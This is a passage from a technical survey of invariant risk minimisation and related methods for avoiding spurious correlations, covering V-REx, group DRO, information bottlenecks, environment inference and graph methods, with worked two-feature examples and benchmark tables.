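The table suggests another way to detect S. The risk of 0.6C is the same everywhere, and the risk of 0.6S is not. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the gradient penalty with the variance of the training risks. Their method, V-REx, minimises

Σ Rₑ + γ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where m is the number of training environments and γ sets the weight of the variance.

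The reasoning is that the risk of a fixed predictor is a linear function of the data distribution, so differences in risk between the training environments continue beyond them. The risk of 0.6S rises by 0.48 as β goes from 0.1 to 0.3. From β = 0.3 to β = 0.9, a change three times as large, it rises by 1.44, from 0.88 to 2.32. A predictor with equal risks at 0.1 and 0.3 has the same risk at 0.9.

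An alternative version, minimax REx, extrapolates explicitly by minimising the largest weighted sum of training risks, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative down to some limit. For instance, the environment β = 0.9 corresponds to weights of −3 on β = 0.1 and 4 on β = 0.3. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective than minimax REx.

V-REx has no separate classifier to check, and it also responds when only the mix of inputs differs between environments. It beat IRM on three modified versions of Coloured MNIST in which the classes, the digits or the shades of colour were also unbalanced across environments. However, V-REx handles noise that varies between environments poorly. In the example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the correct predictor has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it even though the predictor's gradient penalty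 is zero. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx did poorly on tasks of this kind, where IRM succeeded.

A model can also reduce the variance by getting worse in its best environment. This is partly intended, since a model that stops using colour loses training accuracy. But it is undesirable when only one of two environments has trustworthy labels. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses that case and shows that the total objective can fall while the risk in the trustworthy environment rises. Its proposed fix holds that risk fixed when computing the gradient of the penalty, so the penalty can only pull the other risk towards it.

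### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has no invariance penalty. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimise the largest group risk:

minimise max R_g over the groups g.

Minimising the largest group risk protects against every mixture of the groups, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest. In minimax REx's terms, this method allows no negative weights on the group risks, so it interpolates between the training distributions and does not extrapolate.

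How well this works depends on what the groups are. If they are the two environments of the running example, the solution is the best predictor for the harder one (β = 0.3), 0.53C + 0.27S. Its risk is 0.57 there and 0.42 at β = 0.1, so the easier environment does not affect the solution. The predictor still relies on S, and its risk at β = 0.9 is about 1.01. The general reason, given by Arjovsky and colleagues, is that under mild conditions, minimising the worst training risk leads to a solution that ordinary training on some reweighting of the same environments could also reach.

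Sagawa and colleagues instead form one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. In the two-piece model, this separates examples where S matches the label from those where it does not. Any weight on S, positive or negative, raises the risk in one of these groups, and the solution is 0.6C. Unlike IRM and V-REx, this method requires someone to name the spurious feature in advance and record its value for every training example.

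The method also needs strong regularisation in large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the maximum nothing to work on. Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group test accuracy under standard settings and with early stopping, which halts training before the network can memorise the rare groups:

| Dataset | ERM, standard | Group DRO, standard | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
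|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone made ERM worse on the two image datasets, because a network that cannot fit all the training data fails first on the rare groups. A much stronger weight penalty had a similar effect on both datasets, and with it group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images, so memorisation was plausibly the obstacle.

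### Adding an information bottleneck

The running example is a PIIF case, and the gradient penalty provides a weaker signal against spurious features under FIIF. Ahuja and colleagues use a small example in which C determines the label and S copies C with a probability that varies between environments. Any classifier that gives C more weight than S makes no errors in any training environment. If risk means the error rate, this classifier is optimal in every environment and so satisfies the IRM constraint. The constraint therefore cannot remove S, even with more environments of this kind.

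Their remedy, IB-IRM, adds an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry as little information as the task allows. If S copies C 90% of the time, a representation with both features has about 1.47 bits of entropy, and one with C alone has 1 bit. Both allow perfect prediction, so the bottleneck selects C alone.

The bottleneck on its own can select the wrong feature under PIIF. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two invariant bits plus some noise, and S is a single bit that matches the label more often than that rule does. Then the invariant features take 2 bits and S takes 1, so a preference for small representations favours S. It is the invariance constraint that excludes S, because the error rate of S varies between environments. IB-IRM therefore uses both conditions: among invariant predictors whose average risk is below a threshold, it takes the one with the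 lowest output entropy. The practical loss is

Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² + γ · Var(Φ) ].

Here Var(Φ) is the variance of the model's output, which stands in for entropy because a continuous variable with a given variance can have at most the entropy of a normal distribution. (V-REx also penalises a variance, but that one is taken across the risks of different environments.)

Ahuja and colleagues prove that in their linear FIIF model the bottleneck solves the problem with or without the IRM constraint, provided the invariant features take no new values at test time and a gap separates the classes. In their linear PIIF model, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, but ERM with a bottleneck fails. The bottleneck also speeds up the slow correction that Nagarajan and colleagues described. In one setting where S matches C 90% of the time, the weight on S fell to at most 0.1% of the weight on C with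 the bottleneck, but was still at least 9% with ERM alone after the same time.

In experiments, combining the IRM and bottleneck penalties did not always work as well as using the better one alone. On a synthetic FIIF task with three environments, ERM and IRM had error rates of 42% and 45%, and adding the bottleneck penalty to either reduced the error to 0%. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck had an error rate of only 2%, but IRM with the bottleneck (IB-IRM) had 43%, close to the 46% of IRM alone.

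### The original Coloured MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM in 2019 with an experiment that later work has often copied. It used the PIIF version of Coloured MNIST, in which digits are red or green, with one label for 0–4 and the other for 5–9. The environments had the same colour correlations that Pezeshki and colleagues later used, so this is the two-piece model with α = 0.25, β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training, and β = 0.9 at test time. Kamath and colleagues study it in that form. Krueger and colleagues later ran their own methods with the same settings, changing only the penalty, and also tried group DRO with the two training environments as groups.

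| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Minimax REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The penalties removed most of the reliance on colour and group DRO did not, as the calculation for the running example predicts. IRMv1 and the two forms of REx differed by no more than the variation between runs. IRMv1 fell about six points short of the network trained on grey images. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the same prediction from IRMv1 still corresponded to slightly different label probabilities in different environments, mostly where the model was very confident, and suspected that there were too few examples there to estimate the difference. Krueger and colleagues mark some of the results in this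 comparison as tuned on the test set, so it is better read as a demonstration than as a fair test.

### What the invariance methods assume

IRM, V-REx and IB-IRM share these assumptions, with some differences in detail:

- Someone has recorded which environment each example came from. The split also has to leave the relation between C and the label intact, and a split on an arbitrary variable can destroy it. Some later methods try to infer the environments.
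- The relation of C to the label does not change. IRM needs only the average label given C to stay the same. V-REx also needs the labels to be about equally noisy in every environment.
- The relation of S to the label varies among the training environments. Two random halves of one dataset do not count. If β is 0.2 in both environments of the running example, the ERM predictor has zero gradient in both, and IRM returns it unchanged. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, saw this in text classification when they varied the gap between two training environments. IRM was no different from ERM at a gap of zero, began to help at small gaps and tended to improve as the gap widened.
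- There are enough environments. In the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues guarantee that invariance in training carries over to all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways, where d is the number of input dimensions and r the rank of the representation. For d = 100, this means more than 199 environments at r = 1 and more than 52 at r = 50. Two were enough for Coloured MNIST, but Arjovsky and colleagues had no theorem for nonlinear models that would say when two suffice.
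- Training can actually find the solution. The gradient penalty is not convex, and it is also zero for a model that always outputs 0, so the result depends on the starting point and on λ. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes the penalty as hard to optimise and found the variance penalty steadier. Another difficulty follows from the algebra in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026). If the weight on S is a product of two small network weights, the ordinary loss changes with the second power of those weights and the IRMv1 penalty only with the fourth. Early in training, the penalty therefore does little to stop the network from picking up S. The variance penalty behaves the same way if all environments start with equal risk.

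## When invariance penalties fail

Arjovsky and colleagues proved how many training environments are enough for a linear model, but did not show what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answered this question for a simple model of classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label is +1 or −1. Given the label, every feature follows a normal distribution whose mean changes sign with the label. The means of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the d_e spurious features depend on the environment. Each environment supplies unlimited data, so any failure cannot be due to small samples.

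If the observed input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution is the ideal invariant predictor exactly when the number of training environments is larger than d_e. With d_e or fewer environments, a model can combine spurious features so that their changes cancel out.

Suppose there are two spurious features, each with variance 1. For positive examples, their means are (1, 2) in the first environment and (2, 1) in the second. Each feature varies in strength, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, which is all that IRM requires. Its error rate is 1.7%, compared with 16% for a classifier on an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, so IRM selects a predictor that uses the sum. In a test environment with means (−1, −2), the classifier on the sum alone is wrong 98% of the time.

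A third training environment with means (1, 1) removes the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same mean in all three. The two-piece model has only one spurious feature, so by this count two environments are enough. But real scaffolds differ in many ways at once, such as rings, size and charge, and a chemist rarely has an environment for each.

For 100 input dimensions split evenly between invariant and spurious features, the new condition requires 51 environments and the older one 53. The difference is much larger for images, because the older condition depends on the number of input dimensions rather than only the number of underlying spurious features.

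### A solution that looks invariant only on the training data

More environments may not be enough when the model is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that nearly satisfies IRMv1 and still fails:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around the mean of each training environment, for each label, wide enough to hold almost all of its examples.
2. For an input inside any ball, output only the invariant features.
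3. For an input outside every ball, output the spurious features too.
4. Put the ERM classifier on top.

With 100 spurious features, one choice of radius leaves at most about four training examples in a million outside the balls. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of the share of examples outside the balls, so it is close to zero. But in a test environment far from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the model behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds roughly 97.5%. The same construction also makes V-REx and several similar penalties fail.

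This proves that a bad solution exists, but training may never reach it. Kamath and colleagues also object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Such an example is impossible in the two-piece model because all four combinations of C and S occur in every environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' partial answer is that ERM should do about as well as IRM if the training environments cover the whole range of possible ones. The running example only partly meets this condition, because its two environments contain every possible input but only two values of β. IRM does have an advantage there.

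### A loophole in the gradient penalty

IRMv1 has a different weakness in the two-piece model because its penalty, unlike the full IRM constraint, checks only whether multiplying the output by a constant would reduce the loss.

Take a prediction aC + bS with squared loss, and write u = 1 − 2α and v = 1 − 2β. The gradient is zero when

(a² + b² − au) + v·b(2au − 1) = 0.

Only v changes between environments, so with two or more of them both parts have to be zero. One way is b = 0, which ignores S. The other is

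a = 1/(2u) and b² = ½ − 1/(4u²).

The second solution exists only if u² > ½, which means α is below about 0.146. The running example has α = 0.2 and the original Coloured MNIST has α = 0.25, so both lie outside the problem range.

Kamath and colleagues use α = 0.1 with training environments β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The loophole solution is then 0.625C + 0.331S. Their losses, which are half the squared error, are:

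| Method | Prediction | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69C + 0.25S | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.8C | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, gradient condition only | 0.625C + 0.331S | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loophole solution relies on S more than ERM does, although C is the better predictor in both training environments. It is slightly too confident when C and S agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors offset each other, so no single rescaling would improve the solution, and it passes the check. The full constraint applies to each output value separately, so the solution violates it.

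Adding environments of the same kind doesn't help, because this solution has zero gradient at every β. IRM selects it over 0.8C whenever the average β in training is below about 0.29. As λ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves steadily from the ERM solution towards this one.

The damage is limited, though, because all three predictors in the table give the same labels and are right 90% of the time. They differ only in confidence. The formulas for a and b imply that b is smaller than a for every α above zero, so with squared loss the loophole never changes a predicted label in this model.

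Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on Coloured MNIST with these settings, 100 times with random hyperparameters. IRMv1 no longer had the clear advantage in test loss that it had in the original version, but it did about as well as ERM. Its disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-piece model.

One repair is to add V-REx's condition to IRMv1, requiring equal risks across environments. This excludes the loophole solution, whose loss varies with β. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses this combination for the two-piece failure case.

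A penalty can also fail by being too strict, because in a finite sample the measured α differs slightly between environments even if the true value doesn't. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by replacing α = 0.25 in three environments with 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and making similar small changes to β. The only predictor that then satisfied the exact gradient condition was the one that always outputs zero. There is no established way to choose a λ that is large enough to outweigh the benefit of using S but not so large that, because of sampling noise, the penalty rules out C too.

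Even the full constraint can select a poor predictor when several features are invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features whose relation to the average label is the same in every environment. One feature is zero, and therefore uninformative, more often in some environments than in others. If it is informative in the training environments, IRM selects it over the other feature, which is equally useful everywhere.

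### Too little diversity

The number of environments matters only if they differ. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a separation parameter γ. They study linear models with normally distributed data, in which k of the d dimensions are invariant and the rest are spurious. For fixed values of the invariant features, they average each spurious feature within each environment and calculate the range of its averages across environments. γ is the root mean square, over the values of the invariant features, of the largest range among the spurious features.

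In the case they analyse most fully, each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple depends on the environment. If the multiples never change, γ is zero, the environments are identical, and no amount of data can reveal which dimensions are invariant. Otherwise the critical number of examples per environment is

n* = constant × k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. The factor k(d − k) is how many numbers it takes to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Well below n*, every method has a large error in the worst case. Well above it, some method succeeds, and its squared error falls in proportion to 1/n.

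Reducing γ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the required sample size by 25. Doubling the number of environments halves the sample needed from each, so the total amount of data stays the same. Under this formula, using a few very different environments therefore requires less data than using many similar ones.

A single spurious feature with a large range makes γ large, even if the others never change. For the formula to hold, Zhou and colleagues therefore also require every direction in the spurious space to vary by an amount comparable to γ. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same number that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. For example, it takes at least 17 when d = 20 and k = 4.

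Their standard synthetic experiments have exactly these dimensions but only four environments, so the formula doesn't strictly cover them. The task is easier because the method only has to pick 4 invariant coordinates out of 20. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct picks from 20%, the same as random guessing, to 100%.

### When recovery is possible but too slow

Zhou and colleagues also argue that invariant features can be identifiable in principle even when no fast algorithm can find them. They start from a problem in which a label depends on one hidden combination of a few variables among many. An exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but they assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can.

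They then add one spurious feature. It equals the label times a strength that differs between two environments, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the only direction that is both predictive and invariant. A fast algorithm that recovered this combination would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument is valid, but it has less to do with spurious correlations than it first appears to. The spurious feature is easy to detect here because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The only hard part is finding a predictive combination, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The starting assumption is also unproven. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem (finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph), but they don't derive it from that problem.

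In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. This is evidence of a gap between the algorithms they tried, and a better fast method might narrow it.

### What the diversity experiments measured

On Coloured MNIST, Zhou and colleagues varied the difference between the colour flip rates of the training environments and used it as a stand-in for γ. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they reduced the bias that all environments shared from 0.9 to 0. Worst-group accuracy was:

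| Dataset | ERM, low | IRM, low | ERM, high | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

IRM improved from 0.61 to 0.84 on Coloured MNIST as diversity rose, but ERM improved almost as much, so IRM's lead grew only from 0.07 to 0.08. At zero diversity, the two environments are identical and give IRM no information about which feature is spurious, so its 0.07 lead there must come from something else, perhaps a general regularising effect of the penalty.

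On the other two datasets, IRM's lead shrank to 0.01 and 0.02. Zhou and colleagues call their measure for real data only a proxy for γ, and for these two datasets it mostly tracks the strength of the spurious correlation. A weaker correlation helps every method, including ERM, whether or not the environments differ. Group DRO, which is given the groups, beat IRM in all four comparisons, by 0.03 and 0.05 at low diversity and by 0.01 on both datasets at high diversity.

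Zhou and colleagues suggest a check to run before blaming the algorithm for a failure. It involves training an ordinary network, measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and taking the median. If the median is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments rather than more data from similar ones. The median can miss a problem if only a few of the learned features are spurious.

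### Benchmarks and the choice of settings

Early comparisons on images were discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets under identical conditions. They trained 45,900 networks in all. No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, whichever of three ways they used to choose the settings:

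| Data used to choose settings | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Average of seven, ERM | Average of seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A training environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Each figure is an average over the choices of test environment. Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%.

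In the last row, where settings were chosen on the test environment, IRM was almost 12 points ahead on Coloured MNIST, so it can find the invariant solution there. But nobody has the test environment in practice. Held-out training data is a poor substitute, because colour is still useful in it and a network that ignores colour looks worse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings in the original experiment using results that included the test environment.

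A second defence is that most of these datasets don't test what IRM is for. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that outside Coloured MNIST the environment probably carries no information about how images relate to labels, which would leave little for a penalty on changing correlations to penalise. They add that their result does not refute earlier work, since other methods might benefit from the same careful training that made their ERM strong.

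Later benchmarks have given similar results. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training on WILDS, a 2021 collection of naturally occurring shifts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) studies a related problem in which the method also receives a few unlabelled examples from the test distribution. It reports that most existing methods generalised poorly on Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST, and that some did worse than ERM. Their failure is only indirect evidence about IRM, because many of them match the inputs of different environments without regard to the label and so can match backgrounds or colours.

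### Shortcuts in text

IRM does much better when someone has built the environments to expose a particular shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on three text classification tasks: whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- In the label-generated version, they inserted a word that depended on the label.
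- In the confounded version, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature.
- In the selection version, they changed how often examples with a matching feature entered the dataset.

Each task had two training environments in which the shortcut was useful but differed in strength. For the label-generated and selection shortcuts, it agreed with the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. At test time, it always disagreed. Test accuracy for ERM and IRM was:

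| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounded | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set, where the shortcut still helped.

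A more natural test used Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired professions, such as physician and nurse, and sampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the association in the test data. Across ten pairs, mean accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and every pair improved. The gain was larger for the five pairs of most similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because similar professions are harder to tell apart from the text. IRM still reached only 47.1% for attorney and paralegal, which is below chance for two balanced classes.

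The results were weaker when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. In a set of film reviews, the name Morgan Freeman was correlated with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. A moderate penalty (λ = 10) raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with misleading names rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The language model may have already associated the names with sentiment during pretraining, in which case suppressing them also removes useful related information.

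All of these experiments used a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear layer on top. This somewhat supports a third defence of IRM, that it works if it starts from good features. The features already represented both the text's meaning and the shortcut, so IRM only had to reweight them. A linear layer also has little capacity to memorise environments as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction. However, Grunenwald and colleagues didn't train the whole language model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from good features and how much from well-designed environments.

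They do cite separate evidence that the choice of environments matters. In a 2021 study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

### Node classification

In node classification, the data form one large graph and the task is to label each node, for example by predicting the subject of each paper in a citation network. A node's label can depend on neighbours several steps away, so a model may have to learn how large a neighbourhood to use as well as which features to use. Varied environments don't remove this added difficulty.

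Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, analysed a simple version of this, in which a node's label depends on an invariant feature X₁, collected from neighbours up to k steps away. A second, spurious feature X₂ depends on the labels of nearby nodes and on the environment. They prove that both IRMv1 and V-REx can learn to ignore X₂ without the graph.

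With the graph, suppose the network collects X₁ from s steps away, and write A for the operation that averages over neighbours. If the network gives X₂ no weight and X₁ a weight θ, IRMv1's gradient is zero when

θ · ‖AˢX₁‖² = (AᵏX₁) · (AˢX₁).

If s = k, then θ = 1 satisfies this in every environment. If s differs from k, the required θ depends on how the nodes are connected, which can vary between environments. A network that correctly ignores X₂ but uses the wrong distance is therefore penalized. IRMv1 also gives too little guidance to correct the distance. Wang and colleagues prove that both IRMv1 and V-REx have several solutions here, some of which use X₂. As with Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction, the theorem doesn't establish how often training reaches one of them.

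Their remedy, Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA), penalises differences between the representations of nodes that have the same label but come from different environments. Such nodes should share their invariant features and differ in their spurious ones, so the easiest way to align them is to drop the spurious features. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the same simple model, CIA finds both the right features and the right distance.

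They tested all these methods on GOOD, a benchmark for distribution shifts on graphs. The table gives average test accuracy over four datasets with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, and concept shift is a change in the relation between features and labels.

| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
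|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74% | 59.57% |
| IRM | 57.59% | 59.46% |
| V-REx | 58.46% | 59.83% |
| CIA | 59.68% | 60.89% |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94% | 63.03% |

IRM and V-REx scored within a point of ERM, much as they did on DomainBed. CIA did slightly better, but some of these differences were small compared with the noise. On WebKB, a small dataset of university web pages, IRM's accuracy under covariate shift had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs. On Arxiv, a much larger citation network, CIA beat ERM by less than a point in every test with this network.

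CIA can also fail when its penalty is too heavy. On a synthetic four-class task, a heavy penalty reduced its accuracy to the chance level of 25% after about 50 passes through the data, because the nodes' invariant features had become too similar as well. Like IRM, CIA needs environment labels, which are rarely available for nodes.

CIA-LRA, the last row of the table, addresses both problems. It aligns only nodes of the same class that lie within a few steps of each other, since their invariant features are probably alike. It weights each pair using the labels of the nodes' neighbours instead of environment labels. A pair gets more weight if the two nodes differ in their mix of neighbours from other classes, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that their spurious features differ. It gets less weight if they differ in their share of neighbours from their own class, a sign that their invariant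 features differ.

On Cora, another citation network, the full method averaged 65.42%, compared with 61.14% for IRM and 61.32% for V-REx. Removing any one component lowered the score by between 1.5 and 2.2 points. The method depends on neighbours' labels being informative about both kinds of feature. It has no direct equivalent for molecules, where each graph has a single label and no neighbouring graphs.

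## Learning invariance without environment labels

An invariance penalty can only be computed if each training graph's environment is known, and molecular datasets seldom record this in a usable form. A program can label every molecule with its scaffold, but there are too many distinct scaffolds to use as environments. *Learning Substructure Invariance for Out-of-Distribution Molecular Representations* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reports 19,076 scaffold environments among the 41,127 molecules of one standard dataset. That is about two molecules per environment, far too few to estimate how a feature relates to the label. For comparison, the paper cites a benchmark of tissue images that has 5 environments for about 456,000 images.

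Merging scaffolds into a few larger groups takes expert judgement about which differences matter. *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) describes a drug dataset with 6,881 scaffolds, whose average pairwise similarity is only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Many methods therefore try to find a substitute for environment labels. Most of these substitutes work either only when C is the better predictor in training or only when S is.

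### Splitting the data by a biased model's mistakes

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced, looks for the environments that would embarrass an ordinary model most:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data with ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 gradient penalty as large as possible.
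3. Train a new model with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

In the two-piece model with α = 0.2 and a pooled β of 0.1, the ERM model follows S. The split that maximises its penalty puts the examples where S matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. C matches the label 80% of the time in both, because the two flips are independent. These environments differ much more in how often S matches the label than the original Coloured MNIST environments do. On that dataset, IRM scored 68.4% with EIIL's environments and 65.5% with the original ones.

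With a pooled β of 0.3, the reference model follows C instead. C then always matches the label in one inferred environment and never in the other, while S matches it 70% of the time in both, so IRM discards C and keeps S. EIIL therefore assumes that S is the stronger predictor, or at least that the reference model relies on S.

Creager and colleagues confirmed this by varying the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST, which changes how well the digit predicts the label. Colour matched the label 85% of the time on average. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it fell between IRM and ERM, and below 10% it failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded classifier that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the poor results with few flipped labels came from the choice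 of reference model.

The choice of reference model can depend on more than predictive strength. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model, probably because networks learn the background early. But someone still has to decide when to stop training, and Creager and colleagues leave open how to choose a reference model in general. They suggest using validation data with the kind of shift expected at test time.

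Learning from Failure (LfF; Nam et al., 2020) trains a biased and a debiased network together, without forming environments. It gives an example more weight in the debiased network's loss if the biased network does badly on it compared with the debiased one. With β = 0.1, S is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so the examples where S is wrong need nine times the weight of the others before S stops predicting the label. If the biased network has learned C instead, LfF gives more weight to the examples where C is wrong, and the debiased network learns to avoid C.

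DisC, a 2022 method by Fan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to graphs. It extracts the spurious subgraph and treats the remainder as invariant. To find the spurious subgraph, it uses a generalised cross-entropy loss, which multiplies an example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at p = 0.1. The model thus concentrates on examples it already gets right, which exaggerates whatever feature it learned first. If that feature is the functional group, DisC discards it as spurious. Chen and colleagues, in their 2023 study of two-piece graphs, add that DisC can destroy useful information even when S is the stronger predictor.

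### Inferring environments from graphs

Yang and colleagues' own method, MoleOOD, infers environments with a probabilistic model. One network takes a molecule and its label and outputs a probability q(e|G,y) for each of k environments. A second network predicts the label from the molecule and the environment. Both train to maximise

E_q[log p(y|G,e)] − KL(q(e|G,y) ‖ p(e|G)).

The first term rewards environments that help predict the label. The second keeps the inferred probabilities near a prior, such as one that makes all environments equally likely, by penalizing the difference between the two distributions.

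This objective allows the environments to be meaningless. It is a lower bound on log p(y|G), the log-probability of the label given the molecule alone, and a flexible enough model can reach the best possible value while ignoring e. Whether MoleOOD finds useful environments therefore depends on the limits of its networks and how training happens to go.

MoleOOD then trains its final predictor on the ordinary loss plus a second term, the gap between the predictor's log-probability for the correct label and the average log-probability from the environment-specific network. If the inferred environments are uninformative, this term pulls the predictor towards the ordinary ERM solution. MoleOOD also cuts each molecule into fragments at chemically meaningful bonds and learns how much attention to give each fragment, which may help regardless of the environments.

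Graph Invariant Learning (GIL) infers environments from the part of the graph that it plans to discard. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also from 2022, train its parts together:

1. A GNN scores every edge. The top-scoring share of edges becomes the estimated invariant subgraph, and the rest becomes the estimated spurious subgraph.
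2. A second GNN turns each spurious subgraph into a vector, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these vectors into environments.
3. A third GNN and a classifier predict the label from the invariant subgraph. The loss includes a penalty on the variance of the risk's gradients across the inferred environments.

The clusters depend on the edge scores, so a wrong mask produces wrong environments. One might hope that the penalty would then correct the mask. In the two-piece model, it does so only when C is stronger. Suppose that α = 0.2, the mask keeps one piece, and k-means sorts the graphs perfectly by the other. The last two columns show the probability that Y = +1, given that the piece the mask keeps is +1:

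| Pooled β | Mask keeps | Clusters follow | Probability in cluster +1 | Probability in cluster −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C (correct) | S | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | S (wrong) | C | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | C (correct) | S | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | S (wrong) | C | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The penalty grows with the difference between clusters. At β = 0.3 the correct mask has the smaller difference, but at β = 0.1 the wrong mask does, so the penalty pushes GIL towards the scaffold.

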